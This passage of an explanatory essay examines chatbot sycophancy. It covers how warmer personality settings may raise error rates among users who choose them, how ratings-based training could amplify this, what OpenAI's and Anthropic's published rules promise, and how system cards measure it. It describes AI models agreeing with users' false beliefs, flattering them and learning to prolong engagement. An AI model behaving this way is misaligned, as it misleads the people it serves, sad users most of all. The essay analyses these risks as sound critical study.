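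An average over all users would be a poor way to check whether a warmer tone makes answers less accurate. Suppose a tenth of users choose extra warmth, and this raises the chatbot's error rate by 11 percentage points when they state a false belief. If everyone states false beliefs equally often, the error rate on such messages rises by only 1.1 points across all users, which the company could easily miss or attribute to chance. The people affected may also be the ones who most want comfort, and in Ibrahim's experiment accuracy fell most when users were sad.

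Ratings could then widen the difference between personalities. If a company trained each personality on feedback from the people who had selected it, any preference for approval among those who chose a warm personality would shape its answers. I know of no evidence that OpenAI does this, but the risk is a reason to keep such ratings out of the reward for accuracy, even if a company uses them for style.

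Selecting "Friendly" is a request for a friendly manner and can hardly be read as consent to be told that a wrong answer is right. The settings that ease the problem of a single default are therefore safest when they change the tone of an answer but do not change its conclusion. A user who wants sympathy without judgement can say so in the conversation, where the request is explicit and applies only to the topic being discussed.

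### What developers promise and what they measure

Both large developers have written rules like these. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should help users rather than flatter them. A model may acknowledge why someone holds a view, but it should not change its position merely to agree, and the facts in its answer should not depend on how the user phrased the question. When users ask for criticism of their work, the model should give firm feedback instead of automatic praise.

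Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rules out even the white lies that many people consider polite. Users can ask Claude for harsh feedback without diplomacy, but the feedback must still be truthful.

Anthropic's document says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend improves their lives, not out of compulsion. OpenAI's document bars its models from pursuing the company's revenue as a goal of their own. That rule covers what a model aims at while it answers but not what OpenAI rewards in training, and a model can learn to keep people talking without aiming to raise revenue.

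Rules of this kind depend on good tests, as the April 2025 update showed. Companies publish many of these tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards report sycophancy scores from automated audits, in which one model plays a user over many turns and another grades the conversation. OpenAI also used its own tests to measure the reduction in sycophancy it claimed for GPT-5. Each company chose its own prompts, grader and definition of sycophancy, so their scores can't be compared.

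The published evidence is less direct for GPT-5.5 Instant, the default that OpenAI advertised as warmer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers factual errors, health advice and emotional reliance, but its sections on safety and accuracy give no separate score for sycophancy. In the emotional reliance test, simulated users try to draw the model into bad responses over a long conversation, and the score is the share of its messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. GPT-5.5 Instant scored somewhat lower than GPT-5.3 Instant, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI saw no increase in such problems when it tried the model on real users, and said it would investigate why its offline and online results differed.

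A chatbot with a good score on emotional reliance could still be sycophantic. It can encourage someone to see their friends more often while also assuring them they were right about a quarrel.
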